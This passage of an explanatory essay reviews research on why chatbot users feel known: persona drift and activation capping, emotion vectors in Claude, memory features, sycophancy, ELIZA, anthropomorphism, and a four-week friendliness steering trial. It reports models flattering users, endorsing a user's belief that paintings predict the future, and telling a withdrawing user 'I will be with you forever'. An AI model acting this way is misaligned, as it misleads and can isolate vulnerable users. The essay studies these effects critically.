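Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the models steady.

The measurements mostly suggest that a model's position on the axis depends on the user's latest message, more than on the gradual change that the word "drift" implies. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a model may move further during an emotional conversation mainly because the messages become more emotional, and a practical question can bring it back. Kwok and colleagues, however, found that the effects of a confession tended to last for several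 turns after the user changed the subject. They scored the wording of replies from other models, so both findings could be right.

Lu and colleagues also give examples of what users might see. As a simulated user grew attached to Llama, the model went from describing its purpose to claiming "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", though it had no other conversations to compare this one with. Qwen told another simulated user, who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever". Both lines sound as if the model had grown closer to the user. Such shifts may help explain why many behaviours in AnthroBench first appeared after the opening turn.

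The researchers could also hold a model in place. Their method, activation capping, checks the internal numbers *h* as the model writes and changes them only if they fall too far from the assistant end:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 6, the formula changes nothing. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the withdrawn user, the capped Qwen still offered support but also suggested that the user contact other people. In a separate test with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced those answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests.

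These results come from simulated users and from fairly small models that did not reason before answering. The axis also measures distance from the assistant character, not friendliness, so a pirate and a devoted companion could be equally far along it.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined warmth more directly, in a commercial model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal numbers over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which they could look for in ordinary conversations.

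The vectors respond to what a message means as well as to its emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the vector for "terrified" became stronger. The model also represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, so it can register a user's fear while preparing a calm answer. The researchers found no sign of a lasting internal record of anyone's mood, although the model can look back at the earlier text.

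They also compared the vectors at the end of a user's message with those just before Claude's reply. They used eight messages, including one from someone who had lost their job, one complaining about a useless answer, and one about 3,000-year-old honey. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case. A warm reply from this model is therefore poor evidence that it has noticed anything special about the user, since the vector rose even for the message about honey.

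Strengthening the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic. One test message came from a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with the vector strengthened it called the paintings "a profound gift". Weakening the vector reduced sycophancy and made the replies harsher. This supports the warmth experiment's finding with a different method, since the researchers changed the model's internal state directly instead of training it further. These results do not show that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that they do. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that these representations only partly resemble the way emotions work in living things.

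### How memory features work

Talking to a chatbot doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted. When the conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it, so a product that "remembers" has to store text somewhere else and show it to the model again later. Suppose a user mentions in March that they are training as a nurse and dread exams. A typical memory system handles this in four steps:

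1. **Saving.** During the chat or afterwards, a model writes a short note, such as "User is a nursing student and dreads exams."
2. **Updating.** The product may combine notes from many chats and revise them as time passes, for instance once the user has qualified.
3. **Retrieving.** When the user writes again in June, the product selects the notes that seem relevant, or simply takes all of them.
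4. **Inserting.** The product places the notes in front of the user's new message, usually within the system prompt, and the model reads everything together.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats without being asked. A more capable version followed in 2026 and can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, which still leaves roughly one failure in six.

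When memory is on, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*). It looks for this material only when doing so seems likely to improve an answer. Temporary chats add nothing to memory. OpenAI turns the newest version of memory off by default for healthcare customers and some other regulated workplaces. Claude and Gemini also keep information between chats. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that people extracted from such products, which suggest that the products usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation.

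ChatGPT saves most of its memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated histories of 80 users. Only 4% followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save", though some requests may have been phrased in other ways, so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher. By the researchers' count, 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT.

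Fifty-two percent of the entries contained psychological information such as beliefs, wishes or emotions. One recorded that a user had "a fear of failure", particularly about career decisions. A friend might know this too, but you would normally remember telling them.

If the user doesn't know that such a note exists, the chatbot is in the position of Connie the spy. ChatGPT can display some of its sources below a reply, so the user can see which earlier chat it drew on, but the list may be incomplete. Users can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, so it sounds as if it knows less about the user, but leaves the original chat or file in place.

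### Whether memory makes a model more agreeable

Jain and colleagues used their students' conversations to test this. They took ten quarrels from the same Reddit forum as the *Science* study of sycophancy, again using only those where the forum had decided against the writer. Five models gave advice on each quarrel under four conditions: with no background, with unrelated artificial conversations, with a student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile drawn from it. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

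| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

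For the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, although the conversation contained more information about the student. So knowing more about someone can't be the whole explanation. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts in the profile. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated artificial conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

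Facts about the user mattered more when the subject was politics. The students compared explanations of policy that the model wrote with and without access to their conversations. The explanations moved about a quarter to half a point towards a student's own views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had guessed those views correctly.

*PersistBench* reports much more alarming figures. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with invented memories and questions. In 200 cases, the memories contained a belief or self-image that should not have affected the answer, but it affected the typical model's answer in about 97% of them. In another 200, the memories came from a part of the user's life that was irrelevant to the question, such as school memories and a medical question. These memories distorted the typical model's answer in 53% of cases. GPT-5.2 did best, with rates of 59% on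 the first set and 4% on the second.

These rates don't predict how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. The researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail, and a model failed a case if even one of its three answers was bad. If each answer had an independent 22% chance of being bad, the model would fail about 53% of the cases (1 − 0.78³). Still, memory clearly contributed, because failures became much less common when the researchers removed the memories or replaced them with memories from another case.

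Showing the model fewer memories prevents some failures but causes others. When a strict filter passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, the failure rate on beliefs and self-image fell from 88% to 14%, and irrelevant memories stopped causing failures. But the models also failed to use helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can choose between ignoring a memory, limiting its influence, updating it and using it. All these studies score single answers or short exchanges, unlike the four-week trial of friendliness, which also included a condition with memory.

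### What the model could justifiably say

With "I can't face tomorrow", the sources differ in how much they would support. The records in this table are invented.

| What the model has to go on | A reply it could justify | What would still be a guess |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | "What's happening tomorrow?" | That tomorrow is a big day |
| The user's wording in many messages | "Would it help to talk it through, or to make a plan?" | That the user is an anxious person |
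| An interview mentioned earlier in the chat | "Is it the interview?" | How the user felt before other interviews |
| A saved note that the user dreads exams | "You've told me you dread exams. Is there one tomorrow?" | That the user passed the earlier ones |
| Past chats about two exams and their results | "You felt like this before your last two exams, and you passed both. Is it another one?" | That the user "always" feels this way |

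The table leaves out shifts in persona because they supply no facts about the user. After twenty emotional messages, a model may be more likely to write "you always get through it", but it has no better grounds for the claim unless those messages described earlier difficult times.

Even a complete history of someone's chats would be a poor basis for saying what they always do or feel, because people choose when to write. Suppose a student sits ten exams, dreads two of them, and talks to the chatbot about exams only on those two evenings. The chats would show dread before every exam the student mentioned, although the student was calm before the other eight, as a flatmate would have seen. The record of exam results may be just as misleading, since a student who failed might not come back to report it.

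## Why users feel known by a chatbot

A reply can make a user feel known even if it goes well beyond the evidence. Computer programs had this effect long before language models existed, using very little information about the user.

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stored template, swapping "I" and "you" as needed. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule for "I can't" would turn "I can't face tomorrow" into something like "How do you know you can't face tomorrow?"

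ELIZA also had a simple memory. It saved some phrases that began with "my" and used them later, when it found no keyword in the user's message. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman types "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. ELIZA produced this seemingly perceptive question only because it had no rule for "bullies".

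Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. ELIZA drew people in by asking questions, and they supplied the understanding themselves. Modern models more often state assumptions about the user. Unlike a question such as "In what way?", a statement such as "You always get through it" can be wrong, and the user may notice.

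Current chatbots still reflect what users tell them, though they more often name users' feelings than repeat their words. *Generative Confidants* (2026) combined diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from people who had turned to AI for emotional support. With 14 participants, the chatbot usually began by reflecting their emotions, in phrases such as "It sounds like you're going through...". The researchers think this is probably why some of them felt heard.

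Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. She presumably knew it was a program, so ignorance alone can't explain why people respond to chatbots as they do.

### Three explanations

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond socially to computers automatically, even when they know what a computer is. In one experiment from this line of research, people rated a computer that had just tutored them. Those who entered their ratings on that same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used a different one, as if to spare its feelings.

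On this account, human-like wording should affect users whatever they believe, and an "AI" label should make little difference. But the original effect may have faded. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and did not find the effect. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer view, that people adjust how sociably they treat a technology according to its human-like cues. A chatbot has far more of these cues than a 1990s desktop computer, so the theory could hold for chatbots even if it fails for desktops.

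Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism in 2007 that also explains why some people see more humanity in a machine than others do. It has three factors:

- **Knowledge about people.** We know more about humans than about anything else that acts, so human-like features make us reason about a machine as if it were a person.
- **The wish to understand.** Treating a machine as a person is a way to explain and predict what it does.
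- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact are more likely to find it in something else.

The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism when a chatbot sounds human, when its behaviour is puzzling, and when the user is lonely. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, used the three factors to classify the findings of 35 studies, but this doesn't test the theory. They also cite evidence that people who use chatbots more see them as more human-like, and link this to the wish to understand. The evidence could equally count against that factor, because a familiar chatbot should be less puzzling.

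The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then a description supposedly based on their answers. Every student received the same description, mostly taken from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

This is a mistake because a statement that fits most people is weak evidence that the speaker knows you. Suppose that someone who knows you would always describe you correctly. A stranger who says something true of 90% of people will also be right 90% of the time, so a correct statement of this kind multiplies the odds that the speaker knows you by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the statement is true of just 2% of people, it multiplies the odds by 50. "You always get through it" fits most people, so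 it should barely change a user's estimate of whether the chatbot knows them, but it may feel like a statement that fits few people.

If the Barnum effect explains why users feel known, a sympathetic reply written for someone else should make them feel almost as known as one written for them. Researchers could test this by swapping replies between users with similar problems. Experiments on feeling heard have instead mostly varied who wrote the reply or who the reader thinks wrote it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) offers some indirect support for the Barnum explanation, reporting that people like AI's sympathy even though it follows templates. However, a reply that follows a template can still contain details that fit only one user.

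### Feeling heard, with and without a label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply from Bing Chat or a human, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from AI or a human. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but believing a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size and roughly cancelled out, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes.

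In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues at the Hebrew University also found that people rated identical AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Participants gave lower ratings even if they only suspected that a human had used AI. The effect came mainly from messages that emphasised shared feeling and care (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). This makes sense, because "I feel your pain" means little if the writer may feel nothing, whereas an accurate explanation of why you are upset is useful whoever wrote it.

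A more recent pair of experiments, reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), found a much smaller penalty. Participants rated advice for someone facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. Human advice averaged 3.64 and 3.52 respectively. The label's effect was too small to meet the researchers' standard for significance, even though they had excluded people who couldn't remember which label they had seen, which should have made an effect easier to detect.

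One likely reason for the difference is that these participants were judging advice for somebody else. A person in mourning may care much more about who wrote a letter of condolence than other readers do, even if they all admire it. Festor and colleagues also chose the texts that earlier readers found most human-like, so their result may not apply to typical chatbot prose.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between empathy from a human and from an AI, with the source always labelled truthfully. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as more empathetic than the human's and felt more comforted, cared for and validated.

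The size of the AI's advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, five student assistants wrote 40 replies each, and the AI led by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. In the third, the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from other people whose replies had earned high ratings, and the lead fell to 0.21 points. In the fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives, other members of the public wrote the human replies, and the AI led by 0.26 points.

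*Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports a newer experiment on verbal harassment that found a larger gap, even when the human replies came from experts. Feeling heard averaged 5.43 after replies from a language model, 4.15 after those from human experts and 4.39 after those from non-experts. So expertise doesn't guarantee that a person's reply will make someone feel heard. But the humans in these experiments were generally strangers to the recipient. Researchers would need to include friends to find out whether a chatbot makes people feel as well known as a friend does.

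### When an AI label helps

Knowing that a reply comes from AI can also be a relief. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for work at a bookstore and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. The participants wrote about the encounter and then all heard the same recorded message of support, which half believed came from a co-worker and half from an AI system.

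Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.45) and less anxious (3.19, compared with 3.73). A second study with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline, and the AI still caused less fear of judgement than either human. The researchers ran both studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A third study, from 2023, found the same pattern when 448 people discussed real incidents with a live human or an AI.

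The penalty for the AI label and this benefit are compatible, because feeling heard is different from feeling safe from judgement. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) similarly distinguishes judging a response from judging its source. A user who has been dreading criticism might easily mistake relief at not being judged for being understood, though Raveendhran and Foulk did not test that. They studied people who had suffered only minor slights, and measured the effects immediately afterwards.

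Low expectations may also help the AI. In a separate survey by Raveendhran and Foulk, 199 people expected less empathy from AI than from humans, with averages of 2.69 and 6.41 out of 7. In three further studies, people felt that the AI exceeded their expectations more than human supporters did, and this made its support seem more effective. If low expectations do help, the advantage could shrink as people come to expect warmth from chatbots.

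### Closeness to a partner who knows nothing about you

The experiments described so far measured reactions to a supportive message. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) examined how people come to feel close to someone new in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering the same questions. In their study, 492 students in Germany exchanged written answers with a partner to questions that were either small talk or more personal.

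The researchers had collected all of the partner's answers beforehand, so none of them could respond to anything the participant wrote. Some came from students and others from Google's PaLM 2, which the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer as each of them. Random delays made the exchange look live.

Participants rated their closeness to their partner before and after the main questions by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant more closeness. When everyone believed their partner was human, the AI's characters produced more closeness than the real students after personal questions (4.48 compared with 3.85), but there was no significant difference after small talk. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI did better because its characters revealed more about themselves. The characters used more words about themselves, emotions and other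 people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. This is only a correlation, based on the answers of six students and six invented characters.

In a second comparison, some participants believed they were talking to an AI. The table shows how much closeness rose during the personal questions.

| Who wrote the answers | Participant believed the partner was human | Participant believed the partner was an AI |
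|---|---|---|
| AI | +1.33 | +1.02 |
| A student | +1.07 | +1.03 |

Closeness rose by about one point even when people thought their partner was an AI, which supports the theory of automatic social responses. These people did end up feeling less close, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. But more than half of this gap seems to have existed before the personal questions began, because the rises differed by only about 0.2 points. The AI label may therefore have lowered people's initial closeness more than it limited the increase.

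This is perhaps the clearest evidence that closeness doesn't depend on what the other party knows about you. Participants grew closer to a partner who had no information about them, and a confiding tone was apparently enough. The study measured closeness, however, not whether people felt known. AnthroBench's human study also left that question out. (The four-week trial of friendliness deals with a related error, the false impression of being remembered.)

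### Adolescents and two styles of chatbot

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two written conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and to one parent of each. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to raise it with the group. In one conversation, the chatbot has a relational style and says "I care" and "I've got your back". In the other, it has a plain style. It is polite but says that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it talks about what many students feel.

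Of the 253 adolescents who chose a style or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational style and 13.8% the plain one. Another 27 didn't want to chat with either, and four were unsure. Parents leaned the same way but less strongly, at 53.4% and 28.8%. The adolescents also rated each chatbot out of 5:

| Rating | Relational style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
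| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The data don't really show that the adolescents found the two styles equally helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that they did, because the difference in perceived helpfulness was not statistically significant, but that difference was larger than the one in trust, which was significant.

The two chatbots differ in more than affection. The relational one asks, "Want to talk about it?", while the plain one asks no questions, sometimes sounds like a leaflet, and refers to itself as "it". The adolescents may have liked being asked, or disliked the plain one's tone. A third version that asked questions in a friendly voice without claiming to care would help separate these possibilities.

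Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the plain one (46.6 compared with 51.9, on a scale where 50 is typical). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9) and more stress. This broadly fits the theory that people look for company in machines when they lack it elsewhere. The evidence was weaker for social isolation, the closest measure to loneliness, and no two groups differed reliably on it. The adolescents all read a stranger's conversation, so the study can't show how they would feel after confiding in either chatbot.

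### Belief, play or politeness

Surveys find that a fair number of people attribute some kind of mind to AI. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans how capable they thought ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it could, and those who used ChatGPT more tended to rate its capacity higher. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that about one in five American adults believed some AI system was already sentient. The first figure is much higher partly because it includes anyone who didn't rule the idea out. Both surveys are from 2023, and opinion may have changed since.

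Answers about understanding and friendship are harder to interpret. Many people in the Elon University survey agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. They could mean that the chatbot has a mind that grasps theirs, or only that its replies are more useful than other people's. People who call a chatbot a friend can likewise mean it literally, playfully or figuratively.

Politeness is probably the weakest explanation of the survey results. It may affect what people type to a chatbot or how they rate it when it asks, but an anonymous questionnaire gives them less reason to be tactful. Researchers could measure the effect of politeness by repeating the old tutoring experiment with a current chatbot, asking some users for a rating in the chat and others on a separate form.

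The possibility that users are only playing along is harder to rule out. A theatregoer can say that Othello is jealous without believing that Othello exists, and a user can likewise say that a chatbot cares without believing it. Ratings given right after a reply seem especially likely to reflect this kind of pretence. Wenger and colleagues found that participants rated the AI as putting more effort into its replies than the humans did. They suggest that participants either really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were human because the question made no sense otherwise.

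Festor and colleagues' results suggest that people may also be rating the text rather than its author. The study asked readers whether the author of a piece of advice seemed to have had emotions or experiences similar to those of the person seeking it. GPT-4's advice scored 3.34 out of 5 when readers thought a human had written it and 3.23 when they thought an AI had. If readers were reporting beliefs about the author's inner life, the AI label should have reduced the score far more. When Raveendhran and Foulk asked people directly what AI can do, they gave it low scores for empathy. A high rating for a reply is therefore weak evidence that people think the chatbot has feelings.

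A better test would separately ask the same people how a chatbot comes across and what they think is literally true of it. Researchers could also attach a cost, for example by asking people to give up part of their payment to spare a chatbot from deletion. Even then, some people may not have a single settled view. Jayathilake and Ma list "dual consciousness" about chatbots, which they describe as a form of cognitive dissonance, among the outcomes in their 35 studies of children.

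### What companion users say

Many users would reply that they know what they are talking to and value it anyway. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had relationships with AI companions, mostly on general-purpose chatbots. They also analysed 43 survey responses and nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. One person described loving a companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and saw no problem in that.

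None of the 13 participants had been looking for romance, and some had first used the chatbot for job applications or creative writing. Their relationships had lasted between 4 and 28 months when the researchers spoke to them, and five also had human partners. Five valued not being judged, which fits Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments. Several recognised that their companion mirrored their interests and personality, and those with more technical knowledge tended to describe its behaviour as patterns from its training data.

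Others were less sure that a companion was just software. One interviewee described two camps in the community, those who say "it's only a machine" and those who suspect "a little bit more". Some thought a companion showed a will of its own when it chose its name, disagreed with them or suddenly called them "wife". But these behaviours are common enough in human writing that a model can produce them without having a will. So a person may know that a companion is an AI and still draw doubtful conclusions from what it writes.

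When Lee and colleagues asked moderators of these communities to review their survey, the questions about how human-like people found their companions raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious. The researchers removed those questions from the versions they shared in two Reddit forums. They also recruited through companion communities and TikTok, where people who had tried a companion and found it hollow are probably underrepresented.

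Some of these users have better reasons than most to feel known. They keep "memory documents" that record milestones, past discussions and facts about both the person and the companion, and they remove what is out of date. If the product gives the model this document, the companion's mention of last winter can refer to something the two did discuss. The user, who often helped write the document, knows where the mention came from.

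## A four-week trial that varied friendliness by degrees

Users who keep such documents have some reason to feel known. In a British trial, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute examined what a friendly manner can do without such documents, and how its effects change over a month. They had about 2,000 adults talk to a chatbot every weekday and varied how friendly it was. Gausen (2025) presented the results in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* on the day the paper on the trial appeared in December 2025, and credited Hannah Kirk with leading the work. The researchers revised the paper in 2026, and some figures differ slightly between versions.

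### A steering vector used as a dial

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer of the network. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a strength λ:

*h* ← *h* + λ*v*

Suppose, as a toy example, that the activations *h* are three numbers instead of thousands, (2, −1, 3), and the steering vector *v* is (1, 0, −2). A λ of 0.5 turns *h* into (2.5, −1, 2), a λ of −1 turns it into (1, −1, 5), and a λ of 0 leaves it unchanged. In the trial, a positive λ made the chatbot more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ made it relationship-avoiding, meaning impersonal and functional.

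The Anthropic researchers who strengthened a "loving" vector in Claude had found it by averaging activations. Here the researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted *v* to reduce this quantity:

−log σ( *d*β × [ log(P_new(F) / P_old(F)) − log(P_new(C) / P_old(C)) ] )

F is the friendly reply and C is the cool one. P_old is the model's probability for a reply without the vector. P_new is its probability with *v* added (*d* = 1) or subtracted (*d* = −1), and training picks between these at random. The function σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), and β was 0.1. If adding *v* doubles the probability of the friendly reply and halves that of the cool one, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39, and the whole quantity falls to 0.63 from 0.69, its value when *v* has no effect. When training subtracts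 *v*, the quantity falls if the cool reply becomes more likely relative to the friendly one. Training does not change the model's weights.

Steering the model gave more control than written instructions, though instructions would have been simpler. Increasing λ by one unit raised the score of the steered model, Llama 3.1 70B, by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. An equivalent step in written instructions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. When a simulated user asked the chatbot to be less friendly, scores fell by about four points under written instructions, while the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25. However, the researchers ran this check at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger steering than any used in the trial.

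Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering works on average, but its effect varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours. Steering can also change more than researchers intend. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), the strength of steering affected both the emotion people saw in a text and how easy they found it to understand. If a very friendly chatbot also rambles, people may dislike it for the rambling rather than the friendliness.

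The researchers therefore ran a calibration study with 297 people. Each participant rated the friendliness, coherence and appeal of three prepared conversations and one live one, produced at different steering strengths. They also ranked sets of replies and talked to four versions of the model at once. The text showed signs of deteriorating at 1.5 in either direction, so the trial used five levels: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Within that range, scores on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's.

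In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, roughly as the warmth experiment would suggest. The friendlier versions in the trial were therefore probably more agreeable too, and some of the effects below may come from that agreeableness.

### Twenty conversations in a month

The trial ran in the spring of 2025. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, 1,820 reached the end. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes a day, on up to 20 weekdays. The researchers assigned three things at random:

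- **Friendliness:** one of the five values of λ.
- **Topic:** either personal and emotional matters, such as health, work and relationships, or British political issues.
- **Memory:** either summaries of all earlier conversations, with an instruction to use them, or nothing from earlier days.

This gives 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Because people were assigned at random, a difference in outcomes between the levels of friendliness is good evidence that the vector caused it. The comparison between topics is harder to interpret because the chatbot was instructed to argue for a position in political conversations. The two groups therefore differed in the chatbot's task as well as the topic.

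Participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was in each conversation, and every Friday they answered questions about their relationship with it. They also did weekly persuasion tasks, including one in which they discussed with the chatbot whether to continue with the study. The researchers are reporting those tasks separately. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) explains that this team studies what AI can get people to do.

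Another 1,506 people took part in a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, with the same random assignments, and 1,303 of them answered another survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the long or short study, so those who agreed to 20 conversations may differ from those who agreed to one.

### The impression of being remembered

Participants rated whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations. The figures were 83.6% with memory and 33.0% without, so they could generally tell. But people whose chatbot had no memory still rated friendlier chatbots as more personalised, by 8.9 points in one version of the paper and 13.2 in the other.

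This is the trial's most relevant result on why chatbots seem to know their users. Without memory, every version of the chatbot began the day with no information about earlier conversations, yet what users believed it knew varied with how friendly it was.

This could have happened in two ways. Friendlier versions may have more often written things like "it's good to talk to you again", which implies an earlier conversation. Or people may have assumed that a chatbot so warm must remember them, whatever it wrote. Counting references to earlier conversations in the transcripts would help tell these explanations apart.

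Real memory improved some ratings of the relationship over time but made no difference to most measures. On a scale from tool (0) to friend (100), it moved participants 3.0 points towards friend, compared with 14.5 for friendliness. The researchers suggest that memory added little partly because the friendly versions already gave the impression of having it. The summaries written by GPT-4o may also have been a clumsy form of memory, and a better system might have had more effect.

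### Feeling understood, and being sad to stop

The table shows the main effects on ratings out of 100. The first column of numbers compares the two friendly levels with the two unfriendly ones.

| What participants reported | Friendlier chatbot | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
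| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seeming conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Likelihood of seeking companionship from AI in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Participants who used the friendlier versions saw the chatbot as more like a friend, but on average they still considered it a tool. They formed this view within the first week and kept it.

Participants rated how conscious AI in general seems, not just the chatbot in the trial, and separately whether they believed it really is conscious or has feelings. Friendliness raised the rating of how conscious AI seems by 11 points, but raised belief that it really is conscious or has feelings by only 4.9, and most participants remained sceptical. In the single-session study, friendliness made no difference to these beliefs a month later.

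Topic affected reliance more than the table suggests. Reliance, which measured how much people used the chatbot's advice or wished they could consult it between sessions, was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. These people also felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts.

The researchers treat sadness at parting as a sign of attachment, and call it separation distress. They measured it by participants' agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On three Fridays out of four, participants knew they would be back on Monday. Some may also have been sorry to finish a pleasant paid task, since 93.2% said afterwards they had enjoyed the study. Pay and routine were the same at every level of friendliness, so they can't explain why friendlier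 versions left people sadder. But they make it harder to tell how much attachment a given amount of sadness indicates.

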